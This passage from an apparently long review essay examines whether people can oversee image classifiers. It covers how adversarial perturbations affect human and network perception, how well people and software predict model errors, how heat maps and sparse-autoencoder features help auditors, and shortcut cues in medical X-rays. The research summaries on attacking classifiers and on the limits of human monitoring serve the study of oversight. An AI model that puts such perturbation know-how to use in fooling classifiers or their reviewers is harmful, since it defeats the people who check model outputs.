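| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that change mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat? (or a truck) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

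In the first experiment, people might have chosen the sharper picture. The second experiment used a mirrored change with the same strength and texture as the original, but the unmirrored version looked somewhat more distorted, which might also have influenced people's choices. The third experiment addresses both problems because people's choice between the same two pictures shifted with the question, which a general preference for sharp or distorted pictures can't explain.

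The bias is real but very small. With changes of 2 levels in the third experiment, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time. If observers guess at random whenever they don't respond to the cue, people responded to it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. With hundreds of participants, 52% is statistically distinguishable from 50%, but a single person's choice is almost useless for predicting the network's answer.

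Having a slight bias of this kind is also different from being fooled. A fooled network labels an omelette "cat", whereas a person who finds one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another still sees two omelettes. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify altered photographs one at a time, even with changes of 16 levels.

In a further experiment, changes designed with vision transformers swayed people more than changes designed with convolutional networks. The transformers' changes also followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which hints that people respond to edges. However, people's preference for a picture correlated only weakly with the strength of those edges (0.16).

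### Patterns hidden in the noise

Combining many attacks might reveal a pattern that is too faint to see in one. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues attacked each of 200 photographs with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They averaged the 2,700 resulting changes for each photograph and magnified the average until it was visible. If each network adds its own noise, averaging should cancel the noise and leave whatever the attacks have in common.

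People who saw only these magnified patterns identified the object in the original photograph 80.7% of the time, choosing from 20 labels, compared with 5% by chance. The shape of the object also affected the networks' accuracy. Changes confined to the object cut the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while changes confined to the background left it above 60%.

But people usually recognised the pattern as the object already in the photograph, with light and dark reversed. Adding this negative to a photograph of a shark makes the shark fainter. Someone who could see the pattern would learn which object the attack was trying to hide, but not which wrong label the network would give.

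Attacks aimed at a particular label sometimes added signs of the new object. For example, a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes. Menn and colleagues chose similar animals for these examples because networks can turn a car into a snake in many different ways, which tend to cancel out when averaged. More basically, an overseer could not isolate the pattern without the unaltered photograph.

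### Attacks on robust networks can fool people too

The networks that produced these faint effects all had ordinary training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) instead used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes that Gaziv and colleagues classed as small, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a photograph of the target animal had almost none either.

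Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so short viewing time alone does not explain the effect. The robust networks were still easier to fool than people, who needed changes about twice as large for the same disruption.

Gaziv and colleagues' result comes closer than any other to refuting Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, because they could start from almost any photograph and choose the new answer in advance. But the conjecture allows each pixel value to change by only 1% of its range, and their changes, spread evenly over the image, would shift each value by about 8%.

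Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a similar effect with changes of at most 8 levels on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Their best robust network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then labelled those images, and their answers suggested that 727 no longer fitted the original label. For 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so low resolution alone doesn't explain their errors. But three raters from one team can give only a rough estimate.

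The network's answers to these images make sense to a person, which helps oversight, but a reviewer who sees only the attacked image would approve the network's answer. On Bartoldson and colleagues' figures, that would happen with about 280 of the 10,000 images. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that people and networks will respond alike. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports near-chance agreement between people and four robust classifiers on images chosen to make the classifiers disagree with each other.

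### Invisible, faint or outweighed

People might not respond to the cues in an attack on an ordinary network for several reasons. The screen might not reproduce the cues, or the eye might not detect them. They could be so faint that people barely register them. They could be clear but outweighed by the object in the photograph. Or people might see them and find no meaning in them.

Some changes are certainly invisible because they never reach the screen. But people scored 52% in the paired choices, which shows that changes of 2 levels are not always lost. Similarly, in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed changes they describe as nearly imperceptible that strongly activated chosen neurons in a late stage of monkeys' visual system. They recorded neurons rather than what the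 monkeys perceived, and had fitted their model to those neurons, so the result shows only that very small changes can affect the visual system beyond the eye.

The paired choices also count against the idea that the photograph's subject merely outweighs the cues. The subject favoured neither picture, yet people leaned only slightly towards the networks' choice. For now, "faint" therefore best describes the cues in subtle attacks on ordinary networks. It doesn't fit the static images that Dujmović and colleagues generated, whose dots were easy to see but meant nothing to anyone.

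The photograph could still be responsible, because its detail might hide a weak pattern even when the photograph gives no reason to choose one picture over the other. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to name the target of an attack under three conditions, for which each explanation predicts different results: with the change added to the photograph, with the change alone on a plain grey background, and with the change alone but magnified.

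| If the cue is ... | In the photograph | Alone on grey | Alone and magnified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Chance | Chance | Well above chance |
| Faint | Slightly above chance | Slightly above chance | Well above chance |
| Outweighed | Slightly above chance | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| Visible but meaningless | Chance | Chance | Chance |

The attacks should come from single networks, both ordinary and robust. Their target labels should be unrelated to the photograph, because otherwise people might succeed by recognising the negative of the original object. To avoid the dispute over competing labels, researchers could ask a separate group to describe the magnified patterns in their own words and use the most common descriptions as the alternatives.

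*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 people whether they could tell that someone had altered a picture, with changes of 1 to 8 levels. This isn't enough to show that people perceive the cues in adversarial images, because a person could pass the test by noticing a little graininess in the sky, without any idea what the network will call the picture.

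The magnified condition matters most for oversight. If people can name an attack's target once the pattern is large enough, software that finds and enlarges suspicious patterns could show an overseer that target. Otherwise, better displays won't help, and the overseer will need some way to work with cues that mean nothing to people.

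## Whether people can predict which images a model will get wrong

Most images that a model gets wrong in ordinary use are unaltered photographs. An overseer who could predict which ones the model would get wrong could check them by hand or withhold them from the model. People predict these errors poorly without help, and practice improves their predictions in some experiments but not others. Software trained on a model's past errors predicts new ones moderately well.

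### Expecting the machine to see the barn

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) told people that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes, and asked them to guess its answers. The "robot" was a version of ResNet-50. Each trial showed a photograph and two labels. In one trial, the photograph showed a barn, the labels were "barn" and "flagpole", and the network had chosen "flagpole". Participants went through 150 photographs without being told whether their guesses were right.

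The network had labelled 50 of these photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. With this mix, belief projection shows up as a low score. Someone who recognised every object and expected the network to do the same would predict all 50 correct answers but none of the 100 errors, scoring 33% overall.

| | Correct answers foreseen | Errors foreseen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
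| Perfect recognition plus belief projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| People without help | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| People with examples and saliency maps | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

People without help failed to predict two out of three of the network's errors. The group in the last row saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of each picture that most influenced the network. They also saw four example photographs, which a program had picked to lead a simulated viewer to the network's answer. This group predicted more of the errors but also doubted more of the correct answers.

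The explanations seem mainly to have made people more likely to expect an error. Without explanations, people expected an error on 15% of the photographs the network got right and 33% of those it got wrong. With explanations, those figures rose to 21% and 44%. The odds of expecting an error were 2.8 times as high for photographs the network got wrong as for those it got right in the group without explanations, and 2.9 times as high in the group with them, so people hardly improved at telling the two apart.

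Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model errs. If the same rates held for a model that got 90% of images right, people would correctly predict 80% of its answers without explanations and 75% with them. Pure belief projection would correctly predict 90%. An overseer might still prefer the explanations, because missing an error often does more harm than making a needless check.

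Yang and colleagues also found that when people knew the categories well, they were better at predicting the robot's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. They take this as further evidence of projection. But people who believed the robot was nearly always right would show the same pattern, because they would pick the label they thought was correct and would know the correct label more often for familiar things. Some of the errors that participants "foresaw" may also have been their own mistakes, for instance when they had to choose between two similar breeds of terrier. The study cannot rule this out because participants did not give their own label for each photograph.

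### Practice with a baseball classifier

Perhaps people can predict a classifier's mistakes once they have seen how it behaves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people three blocks of 20 pictures that a classifier had sorted into "baseball" and "not baseball". Most of the pictures without baseball showed other sports. For each picture, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, and then received feedback. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each block, so anyone who always expected it to be right would score 14 out of 20.

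In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar features in the classifier's network.

| Average score out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expecting the right answer | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| People who saw only the picture | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| People who saw neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

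Compared with the first strategy, predicting an error gains a point if the classifier does err and loses a point if it doesn't:

score = 14 + errors foreseen − false alarms

In every block, the group without neighbours therefore had more false alarms than correctly predicted errors. Even after 40 rounds of feedback, its members would have done better by trusting the classifier every time. Glasgow and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Nathan Bos and others (2019), in which people also failed to improve over several trials and tended to assume that the classifier worked like their own vision.

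Seeing a picture's neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answer. If a picture of a soccer match has four baseball pictures as neighbours, for example, the classifier may well call it baseball. But when the neighbours didn't match the classifier's answer, people who saw them tended to do worse than people who didn't.

The neighbours also made people in that group worse at labelling the pictures themselves. They labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. On one picture their accuracy was 56%, against 99% for the other group. Some of the improvement in their predictions may therefore come from sharing the classifier's mistakes. A person who mistakes a soccer match for baseball, and expects the classifier to agree, is credited with predicting an error they didn't recognise. In the third block, people in that group mislabelled about 1.3 pictures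 on average, and the gap between the two groups' prediction scores was 1.5. Glasgow and colleagues don't report how much of that gap came from mislabelled pictures, but an overseer who starts to make the classifier's mistakes is worse at catching them.

Some participants worked out part of what the classifier used. One had expected bats and gloves to matter most but concluded that the field and uniforms mattered more. Another reported no change except their own confusion.

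### When practice works

Feedback helped much more in an experiment with an older model that answered questions about pictures. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) gave each participant one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", with 100 pictures, and asked them to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Participants practised on the first 50 pictures and were tested on the rest. Someone who always predicted that the model would be right would have scored 58%. Participants who practised without feedback scored 63%, and those who practised with it scored about 76%. In a separate task, participants guessed the model's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%.

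*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) describes several of this model's habits. The model often settled on an answer halfway through the question, and often answered "2" when a question began "How many". When asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture. Someone who saw the same question 50 times could notice such a habit without knowing anything about the network.

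Explanations didn't measurably improve people's predictions. The researchers tried showing the model's confidence in its top five answers and two kinds of map of the regions it relied on. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's answers when they saw maps that reflected only the picture, and not the classifier, than when they saw no explanation. The experiment included these maps to check that explanations don't help merely by making people pay more attention.

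The difference between the two feedback experiments suggests that people can learn to predict errors that are frequent and follow a simple rule. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites similar evidence from earlier work, in which people had a weaker understanding of where an AI fails when the boundary between its successes and failures was more complex and more random.

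Learning to predict errors is likely to be harder with more accurate models, because they make fewer errors to learn from. A person has to look at about 500 images to see ten errors by a model that is right 98% of the time. But some recent models show simple error patterns on hard tasks, such as the undercounting in crowded pictures that Zhang and colleagues found, and an overseer could learn those quickly.

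### What people assume about a machine's abilities

Researchers have studied people's expectations of language models in more detail than their expectations of image classifiers. The language model experiments used text, but they help explain why people make bad predictions.

People mispredict a model's errors partly because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, though about half as strongly as they expected this of another person. They also took a failure on an easy problem as a worse sign than a failure on a hard one.

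This assumption can lead to bad decisions even after a lot of feedback. In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. So the way a company presents a system can affect how well people predict it.

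Kelly and colleagues asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how many questions another player had got right. The other player was either a person or an AI of similar accuracy. Without feedback, people expected another person to beat their own score by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat it by 3.0. They also expected an AI to be about equally good at every topic. Even after 16 rounds of feedback, their estimates did not match the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

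In this experiment, people's estimates of the AI's score depended less on how well they thought they had done than their estimates of another person's score did. But *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports that when people predicted which economic choices GPT-4o would make for a user, their predictions leaned strongly towards their own choices, about as much as when they predicted other people's choices. The researchers found no sign that experience with AI reduced this projection.

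The results are compatible because they come from different kinds of questions. The questions used by He and colleagues were about matters of preference, such as how much risk to take, while Kelly and colleagues asked how well a machine would do on questions with correct answers. Both kinds of judgment can be involved when people predict how a model will classify a photograph of a barn. They may expect the model to label it a barn because they see a barn themselves, or because they think machines are good at recognizing images, and in either case they will not foresee the error.

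A model with uneven abilities can be less useful than a weaker one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users who conclude that the second model can do all mathematics will ask it questions they would never have asked the first, and get wrong answers. Similarly, an image classifier that correctly identifies rare orchids could lead people to trust it to identify cows.

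To measure this, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements. Each person saw how a model had answered one question and said whether that changed their expectations about another. The researchers trained a program to predict these changes and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight real models, all of which are now old. GPT-4 fitted best for users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst for users who required 99%. The differences at 99% were small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1.

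Wrong expectations about AI don't always change how people use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that whether an AI tool had failed on easier or harder tasks affected how well people expected it to perform, but overall had little effect on how much they relied on it. Reliance differed only among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, so wider familiarity with AI may be weakening the assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines.

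### Software that predicts errors

A model's errors can follow a pattern that people don't notice. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, looked for such patterns in three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked each model roughly 17,000 questions about everyday photographs. They asked each question three times and counted an error only when all three answers were wrong.

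They then trained a small network to predict these errors before the model had answered. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, processed the photograph and the question, and the network used Qwen's internal activity and 22 measures of Qwen's uncertainty. It received no output from the model whose errors it was predicting. The approach works partly because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

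The usual measure of such a tool is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen question that the model got wrong than to a randomly chosen one that it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hou and colleagues' tool scored between 0.79 and 0.81.

For yes-or-no predictions, AUROC is the average of the share of errors foreseen and the share of correct answers foreseen. By that formula, the people in Yang and colleagues' experiment scored 0.59 without help and 0.61 with explanations. The comparison is rough because the pictures and models differed, and because the tool had learned from thousands of past errors while the people had no feedback. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, people who had practised (76%) did better than software that used only the picture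 and the question (65%), but worse than software that used the model's full list of confidences (81%). The researchers warn against using these results to judge the relative abilities of people and software.

A good AUROC can still mean many false alarms, because errors are much rarer than correct answers. The table uses Hou and colleagues' figures to show what an overseer would see for every 100 errors.

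| Model | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 76 | about 109 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61 | about 108 | 39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67 | about 201 | 33 |

The models also shared many failures. In each pair of models, both missed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one missed. If each had missed 15% of the questions and their errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 8%. Hou and colleagues sorted the errors into 12 types, such as miscounting or misreading text, and found that when two models failed on the same question, the type matched 71% to 76% of the time. These matches are limited evidence of a shared cause, because the question largely determines the type of error. For example, two models that miscount the sheep in a field both make a counting error, even if one overlooks a sheep in the shade and the other counts a rock as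 a sheep.

This experiment didn't include people answering the same questions. Some of the errors the tool predicted may have come from blurred photographs or ambiguous questions, which a person would have flagged too. Errors on pictures that people find easy matter most for the debate about unfamiliar categories, and the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the tool predicts those.

### A warning without a reason

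If software can predict a failure that people can't, whether the failure counts as predictable depends on what the overseer needs to do. A hospital deciding which scans to send to a second radiologist needs only a ranking by risk. It can measure how many errors the ranking catches and how many false alarms it causes without anyone understanding why a particular scan is risky. Durán and Formanek's account of reliability requires this kind of evidence.

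A ranking of images is less useful before the images exist. A passenger who knows that a car does worse on winding roads can plan a trip that avoids the mountains. A tool that scores one image at a time gives a warning only once the car is on the mountain road. The car's developer could run the tool on sample mountain photographs beforehand, but this would help only if the tool's scores were still accurate for mountain roads.

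That condition may fail when people most need the warning. Suppose the developers of the pneumonia classifier had trained a failure predictor at the hospitals where the classifier did well. The metal tokens would have caused few errors there, so the predictor would have had little chance to learn that the tokens were a risk. Someone would then have to foresee the predictor's failures as well as the classifier's. Hou and colleagues have some evidence that what such software learns can apply to new questions and models. They trained a second program to write a short hint for each question, warning the model about the kind of mistake it was likely to make. The hints raised accuracy on three sets of questions and five models that the program had not trained on, but all the questions were about natural images.

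A warning also doesn't identify the cause of an error, which an auditor needs to know. Knowing the likely type of error helps a little, since a reviewer who expects a miscount can count again. Hou and colleagues' software included the right type in its top two guesses 73% to 78% of the time. *ViLU* (2025) learns to recognise failures directly from the misclassifications of CLIP-type models. *FailSAE* (2026) separates errors on familiar images, out-of-distribution images and adversarial examples, and uses a sparse autoencoder to try to make its predictions interpretable. Knowing whether an error comes from an unfamiliar camera or an attack is more useful than a risk score alone to someone deciding what to do next.

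A warning that reviewers can understand is useful only if it improves their decisions. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a way to test this for people who can't see the image, such as blind users of a vision-language model. Participants read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, sometimes with a score for the explanation's quality, and judge whether the answer is right. This measures whether people recognise an error after the model has answered, which is a different skill from predicting one.

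*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues for changing the AI systems instead, by building in the mental processes behind human behaviour so that people can anticipate and correct the systems' failures. If that worked, overseers could rely on their own judgement in situations no one had trained a tool for. Until then, it is reasonable to let software decide which answers to check, as long as someone keeps testing it on recent images. The software can't replace an understanding of why the model fails.

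### Putting people and software to the same test

The experiments so far used different models, images and amounts of practice, so they can't show how much people could improve or whether the software has an advantage on the errors that people find surprising. A better experiment would have people and the software predict the same current model's errors on the same unaltered photographs from one real use, such as road scenes. The photographs would need to include several hundred that the model gets wrong.

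People would first label each photograph and then state the probability that the model would get it wrong. Asking for both would separate the ability to predict the model's errors from mistakes that the person and the model share, and the researchers could calculate an AUROC using only photographs that the person had labelled correctly. One group would have no practice, another would get feedback on several hundred photographs, and a third would be professionals who already work with the model. The researchers would train one failure predictor on the same photographs that people had practised on, and another on many thousands. Finally, everyone would repeat the test without further feedback on photographs from a new city and a different camera.

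If practised people predicted the model's errors nearly as well as the better predictor, belief projection would be a beginner's mistake, and the remedy would be to train overseers. If they stayed near 0.6 while the software reached 0.8 in both cities, the errors would follow a pattern that people miss, and overseers would have good reason to use the software to choose what to check. If both people and software fell close to 0.5 in the new city, neither experience nor software could replace measuring the model's errors again in each new place.

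## Whether overseers can find and correct features that have no human name

To correct a model's errors, an auditor has to find the cue that causes them, and most methods for doing this work best when the auditor already suspects the right cue.

### How an auditor looks for a cue

Suppose a classifier recognises freight cars partly by the graffiti on them, and an auditor wants to find out what it uses. The auditor can try four things:

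1. Look at heat maps, also called saliency maps. A map might highlight the side of the wagon. It doesn't show whether the paint, the lettering or the ribbed metal mattered, so the auditor has to supply the description.
2. Collect the images that most strongly activate one unit of the network, and look for what they share. Most people would notice graffiti. If the images share a faint pixel pattern, the auditor will see unrelated pictures, or settle on something else they happen to have in common.
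3. Compare accuracy on subgroups, such as wagons with and without graffiti. Someone first has to decide that graffiti is worth recording.
4. Remove the suspected cue, for instance by painting over the graffiti, and measure accuracy again. This is the best evidence that the network uses the cue, but the auditor has to know what to remove.

An auditor with no suspicion can still cover the picture one square at a time. That works if the cue sits in one place.

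Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in training images so they knew what their models relied on. They tested whether three kinds of explanation, including heat maps, would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a cue the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may detect unknown cues.

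### Heat maps made people worse at guessing

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), Shen and Huang showed people a photograph and its correct label, and told them that a classifier had mislabelled it. People then picked the classifier's answer from five options, four of which were random ImageNet labels. In the stricter of two experiments, five people saw each of 200 photographs with heat maps and five others saw it without. Accuracy was 73% without the maps and 63% with them. The other experiment used different photographs for the two conditions, and accuracy was 81% without the maps and 73% with them.

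The table shows the stricter experiment, with the errors sorted by their apparent cause.

| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like another kind of object | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled a different object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
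| The "correct" label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for similar-looking objects and for settings were statistically significant. Errors due to the setting matter most to an auditor, because they come from shortcuts. For example, the classifier labelled one bathroom "shower curtain" although it had no curtain. Someone looking at the whole room might think of a shower curtain, but the maps may have drawn attention to particular patches instead.

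Each person saw five maps from three methods at once, and might have done better with one well-chosen map. The random options also made the task easier than a real audit, where nobody supplies a list of possible answers.

### A cue that auditors could name

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and audited them. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with it came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. The networks did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

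Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. A second program, which learned to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases and vice versa, often added or removed the same letters. It also changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease.

The researchers could now test a specific hypothesis, so they swapped the letters between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the first image, and only four did on the second. Moving the shoulders in a healthy X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These factors come from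 individual images, but the comparison with random patches makes it hard to dismiss the letters as an accident of the heat maps.

### A cue that auditors could not name

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing, even at hospitals whose images the networks had not seen in training.

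The researchers then tested the explanations they could think of.

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray without bone density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| Images with the regions highlighted by heat maps covered | 0.67 or higher |

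The networks usually performed almost as well with one-ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also performed well after the researchers had filtered out so much coarse structure that radiologists couldn't be sure the images were X-rays. No region, level of detail or medical factor accounted for this performance.

Gichoya and colleagues grant that many small differences together could partly explain how networks predict race from X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound, generalised poorly to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known factors that differ between racial groups. The X-ray cue may also have a describable cause that nobody has found yet.

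In their X-ray audit, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race and didn't show that any disease classifier uses the same cue. If one did, an auditor wouldn't know what to swap. In the other X-ray audit, DeGrave and colleagues could cut out a letter, paste it elsewhere and compare the result with a control because they knew what they were looking for.

### How readable a network's features are

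An auditor can look inside the network instead of starting from the picture. Its neurons are hard to interpret because of superposition, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate a layer's activity into individual features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that this works for images, and that researchers can test what a feature does by changing it.

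In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers rated a mix of features and neurons as understandable, partly understandable or not understandable, without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups found features easier to understand than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in early or late ones. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to vanishing points. People could describe these with effort, although everyday language has no handy word for some of them.

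A description can sound right and still be wrong. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested descriptions by using them to make predictions:

1. A model writes captions for small patches of images that strongly activate a feature.
2. A language model reads the captions, along with the feature's activity on each patch, and describes what the feature responds to.
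3. The language model uses that description to predict the feature's activity on the patches of ten new images, half of which strongly activate it.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. Sixteen people tried a similar task with two features. Most of them correctly identified "branches" and "water" but still couldn't predict exactly when each feature would respond. Their predictions averaged correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63.

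The score also did not track other standard measures of readability. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is ambiguous, because the captions may have left out whatever the feature was responding to.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared autoencoder features with attributes that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Even when up to three features could stand for one attribute, they matched the labels much less closely than a classifier trained on those labels did. The researchers also edited photographs to change a single attribute, for example giving a bird a spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features responded. Autoencoders with very many features often did worse on this test than medium-sized ones.

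Both methods measure a feature's readability by how well existing words describe it. If a feature reliably detected something that people could learn to see but had never named, it would score badly on both.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that have no human name. It cites earlier research that extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. People, or at least experts, can therefore learn some concepts that have no name.

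They also think that a new word guards against wishful thinking, because it reminds auditors to check what the feature responds to. An auditor who calls a feature "graffiti" may assume that it responds to everything a person would call graffiti, and to nothing else.

Hewitt and colleagues defend new words against the objection that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well. People could manage without the word "house", they argue, but they would have to repeat the description every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat". A more serious objection is that naming a thing doesn't make it understandable, which they accept. If a cue is too faint to see, people can't apply its new name by looking. Software could still report that "cue 58" was active in an image, and an auditor could count how often it accompanied errors.

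They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. Gemma, a small Google model, had learned a word for one-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

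The word "lack" evidently makes these models answer briefly, but a person would never guess that. An auditor who trusted a model's own account of a feature could therefore be misled even if the account were accurate for the model. The researchers test each explanation by substituting it for the new word. Averaged over seven properties, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, long explanations 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%. Neither paper tried the method on image features, where the auditor would need to recognise the concept in a picture as well as use its name.

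### What happens after a shortcut is removed

Relabelling images removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the cue and the label. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap in performance between familiar and outside images remained. The positive and negative X-rays still came from separate collections, so differences between the collections could reveal the label.

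New data can have the same problem. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, which all came from one region, again did well on images from the same source and badly on images from elsewhere.

An auditor who has found the responsible feature can edit the network instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes this kind of edit for seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, the researchers found the feature by examining one image, then fixed its activity at its typical value. Before the edit, the network ranked a picture containing only the shortcut above a picture of the real object in an average of 14.6% of pairs. Afterward it did so in 9.6% (AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

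These scores can't show what caused the remaining mistakes. The network might still detect graffiti through other features, or rely on something else. This kind of edit doesn't teach the network new cues, but the network may now rely more on the cues it already has. The researchers also knew from earlier work which shortcuts to look for, so the result is little evidence of whether people can find shortcuts that have no name.

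Retraining allows a network to find new cues. The closest thing to a direct test is Gichoya and colleagues' work with altered X-rays. Networks trained on only the coarse structure, only the fine detail or only a small part of the picture could still predict race. They may have used one cue that is present everywhere or a different cue each time. Either way, Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can make medical classifiers "colorblind" by removing information about race.

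### Finding the harm without finding the cue

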